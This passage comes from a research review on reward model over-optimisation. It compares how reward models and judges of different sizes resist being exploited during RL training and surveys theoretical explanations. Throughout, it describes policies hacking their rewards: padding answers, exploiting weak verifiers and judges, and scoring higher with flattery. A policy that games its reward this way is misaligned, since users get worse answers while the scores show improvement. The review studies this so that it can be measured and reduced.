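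The training curves support the same conclusion. Under the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, while under the 72B model answer length was much more stable. The NVIDIA policies could write up to 12,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic's 2022 runs were limited to 32 and could hardly have shown this lengthening.

The policy trained with the 72B reward model was also about 3% more accurate than the one trained with the 7B model on AIME25, the 2025 edition of an American school mathematics competition. Programming scores differed by less than 1%. The team had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the prompts for this stage, so it seems more likely that the smaller reward model damaged abilities the policy already had than that the larger one taught it new ones. Wang and colleagues also describe the effect of the smaller models as a degradation.

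Chat quality improved with reward model size in NVIDIA's study but got worse in the GLM runs. The difference could be due to cleaner preference data, the different benchmarks, or the size of NVIDIA's largest reward model, which was more than twice that of the GLM model that did worse. The main weakness of both studies is that they use benchmark scores to evaluate the policies, with no gold reward for the quantity the reward models had learned to predict.

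### Whether size makes training more stable

The NVIDIA team's early runs with the 7B reward model tended to collapse, and they found three remedies. The first was a KL penalty. The second was to average the training loss within each answer before averaging over the batch, which stops long answers from dominating the update. The third was reward shaping, which limits the influence of extreme scores. It expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the group of answers, then applies the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation above average gets 0.76 and an answer three above gets 0.995, which is only 1.3 times as much instead of three times.

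For each setting, the team reported the best copy of the policy before training collapsed.

| Reward model and remedies | Training step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, KL penalty | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| 7B, KL penalty and averaging within answers | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| 7B, all three | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |
| 72B, all three | 500 | 90.03 | 89.11 | 73.80 |
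| 72B, none | 600 | 91.04 | 89.37 | 75.03 |

Training with the 72B reward model was stable without any of the remedies, and the results were slightly better. Wang and colleagues concluded that only smaller reward models, which give noisier scores, need KL regularisation and reward shaping.

The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the 7B and 72B rows use different policies. The 7B rows use AceReason-Nemotron and the 72B rows use a newer 8B model from NVIDIA, which explains why the ArenaHard scores nearly double. The newer policy may also have been easier to train. The team trained the older policy against the 72B reward model when it compared sizes, but left that run out of its comparison of remedies. That comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the larger reward model from that of the newer policy.

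The 7B rows can be compared directly because they share a policy. Adding reward shaping allowed another 400 steps of training and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by about 2 points, but the style-controlled score fell by nearly 1 point and AIME25 accuracy fell by 2 points. The extra training seems to have improved presentation while making the substance worse, as one would expect if reward shaping delays collapse without correcting the reward model's preference for a certain style.

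Besides using a large reward model, the team tried to keep it accurate by taking prompts from the dataset it was trained on, because prompts unlike those often caused instability or collapse. In early experiments, leaving mathematical prompts in had lowered the AIME25 score by about 2%. Wang and colleagues say that larger reward models handle out-of-distribution answers better, but their final recipe exposed the 72B model to few out-of-distribution questions.

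### Reward models of the same size can differ widely

The NVIDIA team also trained reward models from other starting models on the same comparisons. One was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which can write out its reasoning before answering ("thinking" mode) or answer at once. In thinking mode, it scored 46.38 on RewardBench, which is worse than guessing. The older Qwen2.5-14B, with the same number of parameters, scored 93.22.

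A result below chance suggests a mismatch between the model and its training, and the team suspected that its preference data did not suit thinking mode. Switching that mode off raised the newer 14B model's score to 91.72, still slightly below the older 7B model's 91.98. Wang and colleagues think this is because Alibaba had optimised Qwen3 mainly for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, which matter less for predicting human preferences. Additional preference training did not improve the final score either. A 72B reward model that started from WorldPM, a version of Qwen2.5-72B trained on some 15 million extra comparisons, learned faster at first but finished at 94.08, a point below the ordinary 72B model.

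Parameter counts are even less informative when the reward models come from different developers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open scalar reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other exploited a known weakness of reward models. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of cases. The 20B model, InternLM2-reward, did worse in most categories than several smaller ones, including a 3B model. The test used fixed answers, with no policy being trained against the reward models, which might have exposed new weaknesses. But it shows why size comparisons need to hold the model family and training data constant.

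RewardBench has the same limitation. At NVIDIA, reward models with low scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not always produce the best policy. The team suspected that differences between scores above 90 matter less than a model's particular weaknesses under optimisation. A later experiment with judges gave a clearer example of high accuracy on fixed answers not carrying over into training.

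### Judges from 0.6B to 14B

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, followed the OpenAI design more closely, with a large model as the source of truth and smaller ones trained to imitate it. The task was to write short stories. The gold judge was a 32B Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes counted as better. It matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 other pairs to train the proxy judges.

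The proxy judges also came from the Qwen3 family and had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained two versions at each size. An answer-only judge reads two stories and names the better one, and they trained it by showing it the correct verdicts. A thinking judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and they trained it with GRPO, rewarding verdicts that matched the gold judge's.

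To compare judge sizes, they trained the same 4B policy against each judge with online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the rejected one. Since judges can favour whichever story comes first, each judge read the pair in both orders, and they discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

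The researchers collected new stories from the policy every ten steps for about 460 steps. The gold judge compared stories from different steps and runs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 to winning 91%. Because a single high rating may be luck, they also averaged the five best ratings from each run.

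| Judge | Peak gold Elo | Average of the best five | Step of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B answer-only | 1488 | 1467 | 420 |
| 8B answer-only | 1549 | 1513 | 460 |
| 14B answer-only | 1719 | 1630 | 430 |
| 8B thinking | 1507 | 1488 | 460 |
| 14B thinking | 1451 | 1437 | 440 |

Larger answer-only judges produced policies that the gold judge rated higher, and the improvement continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. The peak score was 231 points higher under the 14B judge than under the 4B judge, which corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons. The benefit of size was less consistent for thinking judges, and the 14B model did slightly worse than the 8B one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a trend in the same direction within one family of judges, with policies hacking the weaker judges sooner.

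Raychev and colleagues also fitted an equation to sixteen runs, including some with other policy sizes. In that fit, doubling the judge's size is associated with a gain in the best-five average of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking judges. The gains from one size to the next were much less even. For answer-only judges, going from 4B to 8B added 46 points, while going from 8B to 14B, less than a doubling, added 117.

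Part of this unevenness may be noise. The researchers trained one policy for each combination, and ratings could change a lot between neighbouring measurements. In separate runs with 4B judges, one policy fell from 577 to 501 between steps 450 and 460, while another rose from 414 to 542. These swings are as large as some of the differences between judge sizes. The overall trend for answer-only judges is still fairly convincing, but the reversal between the 8B and 14B thinking judges is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

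The runs are less informative about the decline, because all five peaks in the table come within about the last 40 steps, and training ended before over-optimisation had much time to appear. The larger judges may have peaked later than the smaller ones, or higher at the same point in training, but a longer run would be needed to find out.

One of the separate 4B runs does show the typical pattern of over-optimisation. The gold rating of the policy trained against a thinking judge fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from the thinking judge itself rose from 1808 to 1972. Across the eight settings in which Raychev and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge, policies trained against thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained against answer-only judges. These averages combine several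 judge and policy sizes, so they don't show the effect of judge size.

The weaker performance of thinking judges is surprising because they were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size when tested on fixed pairs of stories. With the 4B policy, the answer-only judge gave the higher peak at all five judge sizes, by 41 to 269 points, though the 95% intervals for the differences at 0.6B and 8B included zero. Training a 4B thinking judge for 300 steps instead of 250 raised its agreement with the gold judge from 79.2% to 82.3% of pairs, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

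It is too early to conclude that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. The reasoning and answer-only versions also differ in their training, and the gold judge is an answer-only model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only proxies. In a follow-up, a different Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compared stories from the two kinds of run and preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, little more than half. That check did not compare judges of different sizes, so the finding about size depends entirely on the 32B gold judge.

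There is some reason to doubt the gold judge's ratings. In the run with a 4B answer-only judge and a 4B policy, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would probably object to the repetition, but the gold judge compares only one pair at a time and rated this policy highly.

### A weak and a strong verifier

Rubrics let researchers examine individual mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions in medicine and science. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a verifier model credited. One pair of runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, as the verifier. The other pair used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. All other training settings were the same.

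A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, provided the gold reward. The panel used the same rubrics and reward formula as the proxy reward, so any difference between the two rewards came from disagreements over whether an answer met a criterion.

To follow these disagreements through training, the Scale AI team defined an exploitation rate. At each checkpoint, 25 training steps after the previous one, it identified the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited before. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

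exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier starts to credit ten equally weighted criteria between two checkpoints, and all three panel models reject four of them. The exploitation rate is then 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion does not count as wrongly credited if even one panel model accepts it.

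| Verifier | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

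By the end of the medical run in which GPT-4o-mini gave the reward, the panel judged that almost two-thirds of what the policy was newly getting credit for was wrong. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to a peak of about 0.38 and ended at 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B, the model's reward and the panel's stayed close throughout.

The exploitation rate was already 39% at the first checkpoint, when the policy had had little time to learn to exploit the verifier, so much of that figure probably reflects the verifier's ordinary mistakes. The rate can also rise because genuine improvements become rarer, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same. Its rise is good evidence that training had become less productive, but it does not by itself measure how actively the policy was exploiting the verifier.

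The team also found a reversal on an outside test, which used 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The untrained policy scored 0.214. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the improvement, although their scores show a loss of about a fifth. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the score peaked at 0.319 after 350 steps and was still 0.316 at step 450. The stronger verifier gave a later and higher peak with hardly any decline, which is the pattern Gao and colleagues found for larger scalar reward models.

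Answers grew longer in both runs, as they had under NVIDIA's 7B reward model. In medicine, their average length increased 4.1 times under the weak verifier and 2.8 times under the strong one. Judges that worked without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers even to those of the model trained with the strong verifier.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. The team sorted all 53,447 cases by type and found nearly the same mix for both verifiers. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the verifier gave credit to an answer that included only some of them, such as the name of a drug without its dose. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

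The similar mix suggests that the stronger verifier made fewer of the same kinds of mistakes and no new kinds. But the categories are broad and cover most ways of wrongly deciding that an answer meets a criterion. Also, one language model wrote the explanations and another sorted them into categories. Two verifiers with quite different weaknesses might still produce a similar mix.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-OSS-120B is a later model that reasons before it answers. The team chose both for their accuracy from a larger group of candidates, in which accuracy followed size only loosely. GPT-OSS-20B has a sixth of the parameters of GPT-OSS-120B, but it agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria and 90.8% of scientific ones, less than two points below the larger model in each case. Qwen3-30B-A3B,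 which is larger than GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 61.9% and 67.5%. The most useful missing run is one with GPT-OSS-20B as the training verifier, which would show whether a sixfold difference in size matters during training when accuracy beforehand is almost equal.

The panel can also make mistakes. On a separate set of medical answers graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the three panel models did, while GPT-4o-mini did somewhat worse. Some of the credits counted as wrong in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore be the panel's mistakes. This matters less for comparing the verifiers, because GPT-4o-mini was also less accurate by the experts' standard. The team trained only one policy in each setting, although exploitation rose similarly when they repeated the medical run with the weak verifier using larger policies.

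### How the runs relate to the four measures of robustness

The newer studies cover the four measures unevenly.

| Study | Position of the peak | Height of the peak | Rate of decline | Gap between proxy and gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Not compared by size | Benchmark scores only | Not compared by size | Not compared by size |
| Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA | Steps before collapse, with different policies | Benchmark scores only | Not measured | Indirect signs from length and style |
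| Raychev and colleagues | In steps, mostly near the end of the run | Gold Elo | Averages by kind of judge, not by size | Separate scales |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | In steps | Panel reward and HealthBench | Visible on HealthBench | Same scale for both rewards |

The evidence is strongest on how high the gold reward peaks. Raychev and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison by size because they use one model family and one policy. Mahmoud and colleagues provide an independent benchmark, but the verifiers they compare differ in several ways. The benchmark scores in the GLM and NVIDIA runs are less direct evidence, because they measure how good a policy became but not whether the gold reward had peaked.

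Training steps are a poor substitute for KL distance in measuring where the gold reward peaks. A reward model with noisier scores may push the policy in inconsistent directions and move it less per step, or it may reward a simple trick such as length and move it quickly. A peak at step 350 instead of step 200 could therefore mean that the policy moved further before the gold reward fell, or only that it moved more slowly. Raychev and colleagues recorded KL measurements but decline to use them to locate a safe distance, because some had been smoothed and it is uncertain how others were processed.

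The rate of decline has the same problem with units, and only the HealthBench scores allow a direct comparison between a weaker and a stronger reward model. That study is also the most informative about the gap, because the verifier and the panel score the same answers with the same rubrics. In the story-writing runs, the proxy and gold ratings come from separate Elo calculations, so the difference between them has no particular meaning. Hou and colleagues saw the proxy reward keep rising after benchmark scores had levelled off, but they averaged those scores over runs with different reward models, so we can't tell from them how size affects the gap.

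## Why a larger reward model might be harder to exploit

Larger reward models have usually produced better policies, but the experiments show little about why. The reason matters to anyone deciding whether to keep enlarging them, because the possible explanations differ on whether the benefit continues with size or runs out. Gao and colleagues discussed their results using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart's law, which covers noise in the proxy, here the reward model (regressional), answers unlike those it was trained on (extremal), misleading correlations (causal) and deliberate manipulation by the policy (adversarial).

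### Less noise in the scores

In the simplest picture of a reward model's errors, the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus random noise Z, which has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of a gain in proxy reward that is real is

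share = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. With a variance of 1 for both quality and noise, the share is one half, so a policy whose answers score 2 points higher has really improved by 1 point. With a noise variance of 0.25, the share is 80% and the real improvement is 1.6 points.

Noise in a reward model's scores also reduces how much optimisation improves quality. Suppose a reward model is used to pick the best of 100 answers, whose quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With a perfect reward model, the chosen answer would have an average quality of 2.51. This falls to 2.24 with a noise variance of 0.25, and to 1.77 with a noise variance of 1.

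Larger reward models tend to be more accurate on new comparisons, as NVIDIA's four models were, and less noise would explain this. But independent normal noise cannot make the gold reward fall. The share of a proxy improvement that is real is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward, even if the improvement is smaller than it looks. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved the same for a broader class of independent noise in which extreme values are rare enough. They also showed that gold reward under best-of-n can fall only if, somewhere on the scale, higher-scoring answers are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. Independent normal noise never produces such a reversal, so a fall in gold reward must have another cause.

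The fitted laws also suggest that noise is not the main reason size helps. Less noise should raise the gold reward from the start of training, which would mean a larger *a*. But under reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed with reward model size, and almost all the difference was in *b*, which controls how the gains slow and reverse.

### Better judgement of unfamiliar answers

Extremal Goodhart can reverse the relationship between reward and quality. Suppose the answers in the training data have between 50 and 300 words, and the longer ones are usually better because they cover more. A reward model may learn that longer is always better, which works well enough within that range. If optimisation then pushes the policy to write 1,000-word answers in which the extra words only repeat or pad, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

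Gao and colleagues expected that the gold reward fell in their experiments mainly because reward models score answers unlike their training data less accurately, and that this accounted for most of b. On their reading, b is smaller for larger reward models because they score such answers better. NVIDIA's finding that answers grew longer under a 7B reward model but much less under a 72B one fits this explanation well. The OpenAI curves alone cannot confirm it, because they would look the same if larger reward models failed less for some other reason.

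A reward model can also fail by leaving out something that matters. If it rewards thoroughness but not accuracy, a policy can raise its score by sacrificing accuracy for thoroughness. Gao and colleagues cite theoretical work in which such omissions, under certain conditions, lead to unlimited losses whatever the optimisation method. A larger reward model might account for more features, leaving fewer for the policy to sacrifice.

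Causal Goodhart arises when a reward model rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to have an effect similar to that of noise in their experiments.

None of this explains why a larger reward model should be better at judging unfamiliar answers. OpenAI's smallest and largest proxy reward models learned from the same 90,000 comparisons, so the largest had no extra examples of the answers a heavily optimised policy would write.

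### What a larger pretrained model already knows

A larger reward model may be harder to exploit because it starts from a larger language model, which has learned more in earlier training about the world and about what makes an argument sound. A small model and a large one can therefore learn different rules from the same comparisons.

In Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, for example, 940 pairs had a secure web link only in the rejected reply, and 199 had one only in the preferred reply. Penalising links would give the right answer in 83% of these pairs. A reward model that cannot tell a useful link from an invented one may not learn a better rule. A model that can tell them apart could also get many of the remaining 17% right, and training would push it towards that better rule because each wrong prediction adds to the training loss. The two models would agree on most of the training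 data but could give very different scores to replies from a policy that had learned to exploit the cruder rule.

These counts come from a reader's comment on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an online post that studied a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on that dataset. The post used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break down a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. It searched 32,000 features in each of six layers for those that changed the reward most, then tested them by editing answers.

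Several of the features were superficial. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. An answer with a made-up link scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Removing the features reduced these effects but often did not eliminate them, so the features explain only part of the reward. Other features seemed more closely related to helpfulness, such as staying on topic.

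The author suggests that reward models mostly reuse features from pretraining instead of learning new ones, but calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. If it is right, a larger pretrained model should have better features to reuse. One commenter guessed that this reward model was "very dumb" and that ChatGPT's would not have the same problems. The author examined only one model, so the study cannot test either idea.

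Gui and colleagues had two reward models score answers to 500 mathematics problems without seeing the questions. Hiding the questions reduced ranking accuracy only from 81% to 79% for a 4B model from the Skywork family, and from 74% to 70% for the 8B Tulu 3 model. The models therefore relied mostly on the answers themselves. They may have been judging the reasoning, since a written solution often shows what the problem was, or they may have been judging whether the solution looked competent. The models come from different developers, so the difference between their results is weak evidence about the effect of size.

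A direct test would train reward models of several sizes on the same comparisons and measure how much each model's scores depend on correctness and how much on links, politeness and length. Neither study has run this test. Even if larger models did rely more on correctness, this would help only where labellers had rewarded it.

### Rare, very large errors

A reward model's average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most under optimisation. In this example, answer quality again has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and two reward models score the answers. Model A adds normal noise with a variance of 1 to every score. Model B scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly, but overrates the other one by 20 to 2,000 points, regardless of its quality. Given two random answers, A scores the better one higher 75% of the time and B does so 99.9% of the time. The table shows the average quality of each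 model's highest-scoring answer.

| Answers sampled | Model A: small errors everywhere | Model B: rare, very large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0 |

With 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer is overrated, in which case it will get B's highest score. With 10,000 samples, at least one overrated answer is almost certain, and choosing by B's score is no better than picking an answer at random. Best-of-n depends heavily on the highest scores. Even with 64 samples, nearly half the chosen answers come from the top 1% of the score distribution.

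Model B is a crude version of heavy-tailed error, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty does not reliably protect against such error. A policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and giving no better answers than it did.

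Suppose, for example, that the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³, so that errors above 100 occur in one answer in a million. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time gains at least 1 point of proxy reward on average, at a KL distance of only 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors above 10,000 in one answer in 10,000, it gains at least as much at a KL distance of about 0.002 nats. With this distribution, the policy can therefore reduce its KL penalty by producing more extreme errors less often. With a thinner, exponential tail, where the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), both strategies would require a KL distance of about 1 nat.

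Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed and has no upper limit. Their pessimistic result shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. They thought a policy trained with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely keep moving away from its starting point, possibly improving as it went. They also noted that a reward with an upper limit rules out the catastrophe.

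To find out which case applies in practice, they tested a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model based on Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter one, Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the Pythia model and for Starling on the Llama texts. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to interpret.

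Since random sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one they found was so unlikely under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from that model, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search could not cover every sequence, but it found nothing like the enormous errors in the theory, which can be exploited with little KL divergence. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) also found that the upper tail of reward scores for generated answers was close to a truncated normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

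Both results concern the reward scores, and the errors could be distributed differently. If the errors are light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain why the gold reward falls. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, although their reassuring result assumes they do not. They also leave open whether OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models they tested did not.

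### Errors that are larger on bad answers

Errors can depend on quality in a simple way that makes even normal noise dangerous. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, considered tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose that right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few samples, the higher average usually wins. With many, the highest score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer. If both sets of scores are normal, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

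n* = exp((m_right − m_wrong)² / (2(s_wrong − s_right)²))

where m is the average score and s the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Take averages 1 point apart and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, they catch up at about 7 samples. If theirs is 1.25, they catch up at about 3,000. A modest improvement in how consistently a reward model scores bad answers could therefore delay over-optimisation a great deal.

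The researchers checked this pattern in mathematics, formal proof and programming, using six reward models and 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Right answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Three of the reward models came from one Skywork family, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 4B model was the main exception to the larger variance for wrong answers, so these three give no sign of a steady improvement with size.

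Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming, and one involved Nemotron-340B, which has 340 billion parameters. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a correct one 7.6 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The loss was about 17 points for two 7B models, Starling and InternLM2. Even a very large reward model can therefore give its highest scores to bad answers, though these models differ in much more than size.

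Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure of quality among the top-scoring answers at identifying cases where drawing fewer samples would help. So real reward models that make bad errors among the top-scoring answers seem to be weak more generally, unlike Model B in the example. But the test went only up to 32 samples, and a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores would have little effect until the number of samples approached 1,000.

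None of these studies measured how the tail of the error distribution changes when a reward model grows and its training data stay the same. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found that larger language models made fewer errors, but that a larger share of those errors were severe. If reward models behaved the same way, average accuracy would overstate how much protection size gives. But judging an answer is a different task from writing one, so this finding is a reason to measure the tail in reward models but isn't evidence of how it changes with size.

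### Widely dispersed hidden states

Another account traces the problem to how a scalar reward model calculates its score. Just before the output, the network represents the whole answer as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, which one can write as

score = |W| · |h| · cos ψ

where |W| is the length (norm) of the list of weights, |h| is the length of the hidden state, and cos ψ measures how closely the two point in the same direction. If cos ψ is 0.1 and |W| is 1, a hidden state of length 50 gives a score of 5 and one of length 80 gives a score of 8. The score can therefore change a lot without any change in direction.

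Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that training with the Bradley-Terry formula makes the lengths of hidden states too variable. The penalty for a comparison falls from about 0.007 when the preferred answer leads by 5 points to about 0.00005 when it leads by 10, but it never reaches zero, so training always favours a larger lead. They found that |W| stays close to 1, so the network has to enlarge the lead by changing its hidden states. In two 3B models, the distances between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers grew during training and became more uneven. The lengths of the hidden states also shifted when the models scored unfamiliar data, which could produce misleadingly high scores.

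Changing the training formula gave mixed support for this account. Pushing scores further apart made the reward models less accurate, as predicted. But a version that removed the influence of length also did worse than the ordinary formula, which suggests that length carries useful information about quality.

Hong and colleagues use "over-optimisation" differently from Gao and colleagues, to mean that a reward model keeps improving on familiar data while its accuracy on unfamiliar data stagnates or falls. This is closer to overfitting. They also trained a 1.5B policy against an ordinary 3B reward model. In the second half of training, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward, from a separate reward model, levelled off. This links their account to optimisation pressure, but it does not show that dispersion caused the gold reward to level off.

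It is unclear whether size changes the dispersion. The team trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but its main dispersion charts cover only the 3B models. A training penalty that limits dispersion improved accuracy more for larger models within each family. This is indirect evidence that dispersion might harm larger models more, but larger models might also have more useful knowledge to recover once dispersion is limited.

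### Whether the benefit should continue with scale

Reducing noise has diminishing returns. In the best-of-100 example, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 raises the average quality of the chosen answer by 0.47. Dividing the variance by four again adds only 0.19, and removing the remaining noise adds less than 0.08. If noise were the main problem, larger reward models would soon stop being worth their cost.

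If larger reward models are harder to exploit because they judge unfamiliar answers better, the benefit of size should last longer. Under this explanation, improvement need not stop at any particular size, and b fell fairly steadily across OpenAI's range of proxies. How long improvement continues probably depends on what the larger pretrained model adds. Once a reward model can recognise everything that influenced the labellers' choices, more knowledge can only help it reproduce those choices more exactly, including the mistakes. Reward models might reach that point at a small size for short summaries and at a much larger size for medical advice or long programs.

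Greater accuracy could prevent over-optimisation in practice or only delay it, depending on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones, closing that gap brings increasing returns, and over-optimisation soon requires more samples than a developer would draw. If the errors are heavy-tailed, greater accuracy only postpones the decline. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with heavy-tailed errors, a closer match between scores and quality delayed and softened the fall in gold reward. In their theory, the gold reward still returns to its starting average if the number of samples keeps growing.

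The dispersion account gives no reason to expect a benefit from size. If dispersion is worse in larger models, it would offset some of their other gains unless developers also changed how they train them.

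## The case that something other than size protects

Larger reward models are usually more accurate, and the experiments so far make it hard to tell whether their extra parameters add any protection beyond that accuracy. Sceptics can therefore accept every result from 2022 and still deny that size itself protects. In the strongest form of their view, size helps only by making a reward model more accurate, and developers can get the same accuracy and the same resistance to over-optimisation from more or better comparisons, or from better training. A well-trained small reward model would then be safer than a poorly trained large one.

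This view is attractive in practice because developers pay for extra comparisons once, whereas a larger reward model costs more for every answer it scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which proposes combining several reward models, adds that scaling up is not always feasible, because reward models generally start from extensively pretrained language models.

### Equal loss, equal robustness

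Gao and colleagues proposed that two reward models with the same validation loss resist over-optimisation equally well, however many parameters and training comparisons each one used. Validation loss measures how poorly a reward model predicts choices in comparisons held back from training. If the hypothesis is right, a small reward model trained on a lot of data can match the resistance of a large one trained on little.

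To test the hypothesis, the team trained reward models of several sizes on datasets of several sizes, in every combination, then compared each model's validation loss with the gold reward of the answer it ranked best out of 1,000. They describe the result as "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis. The test covers only one optimisation method at one level of optimisation pressure, about 5.9 nats. At that level, two reward models could give equal gold rewards even if one was still improving the answers and the other had already begun to make them worse.

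Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, held model size constant. They trained ten reward models from the same 8B Llama 3 model and varied only the share of training labels they flipped. Each of the ten served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the gold reward a policy gained from optimising the proxy, as a fraction of what it gained from optimising the gold model directly.

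More accurate proxies generally produced higher gold reward, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO (1 means identical orderings, 0 means unrelated ones). But proxies with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different results. As best-of-n pressure increased, the gold reward hardly fell when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but fell noticeably under nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped. A model trained on partly random labels is an odd stand-in for human judgement, but the contrast shows that accuracy alone does not determine over-optimisation.

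A reward model's average accuracy over all comparisons doesn't show which kinds of comparison it gets right. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on pairs of one highly ranked and one middling answer better predicted the outcome of PPO, while accuracy on pairs of one middling and one poor answer better predicted the outcome of best-of-n. They suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards high-quality answers, so the reward model's accuracy on very good answers matters more.

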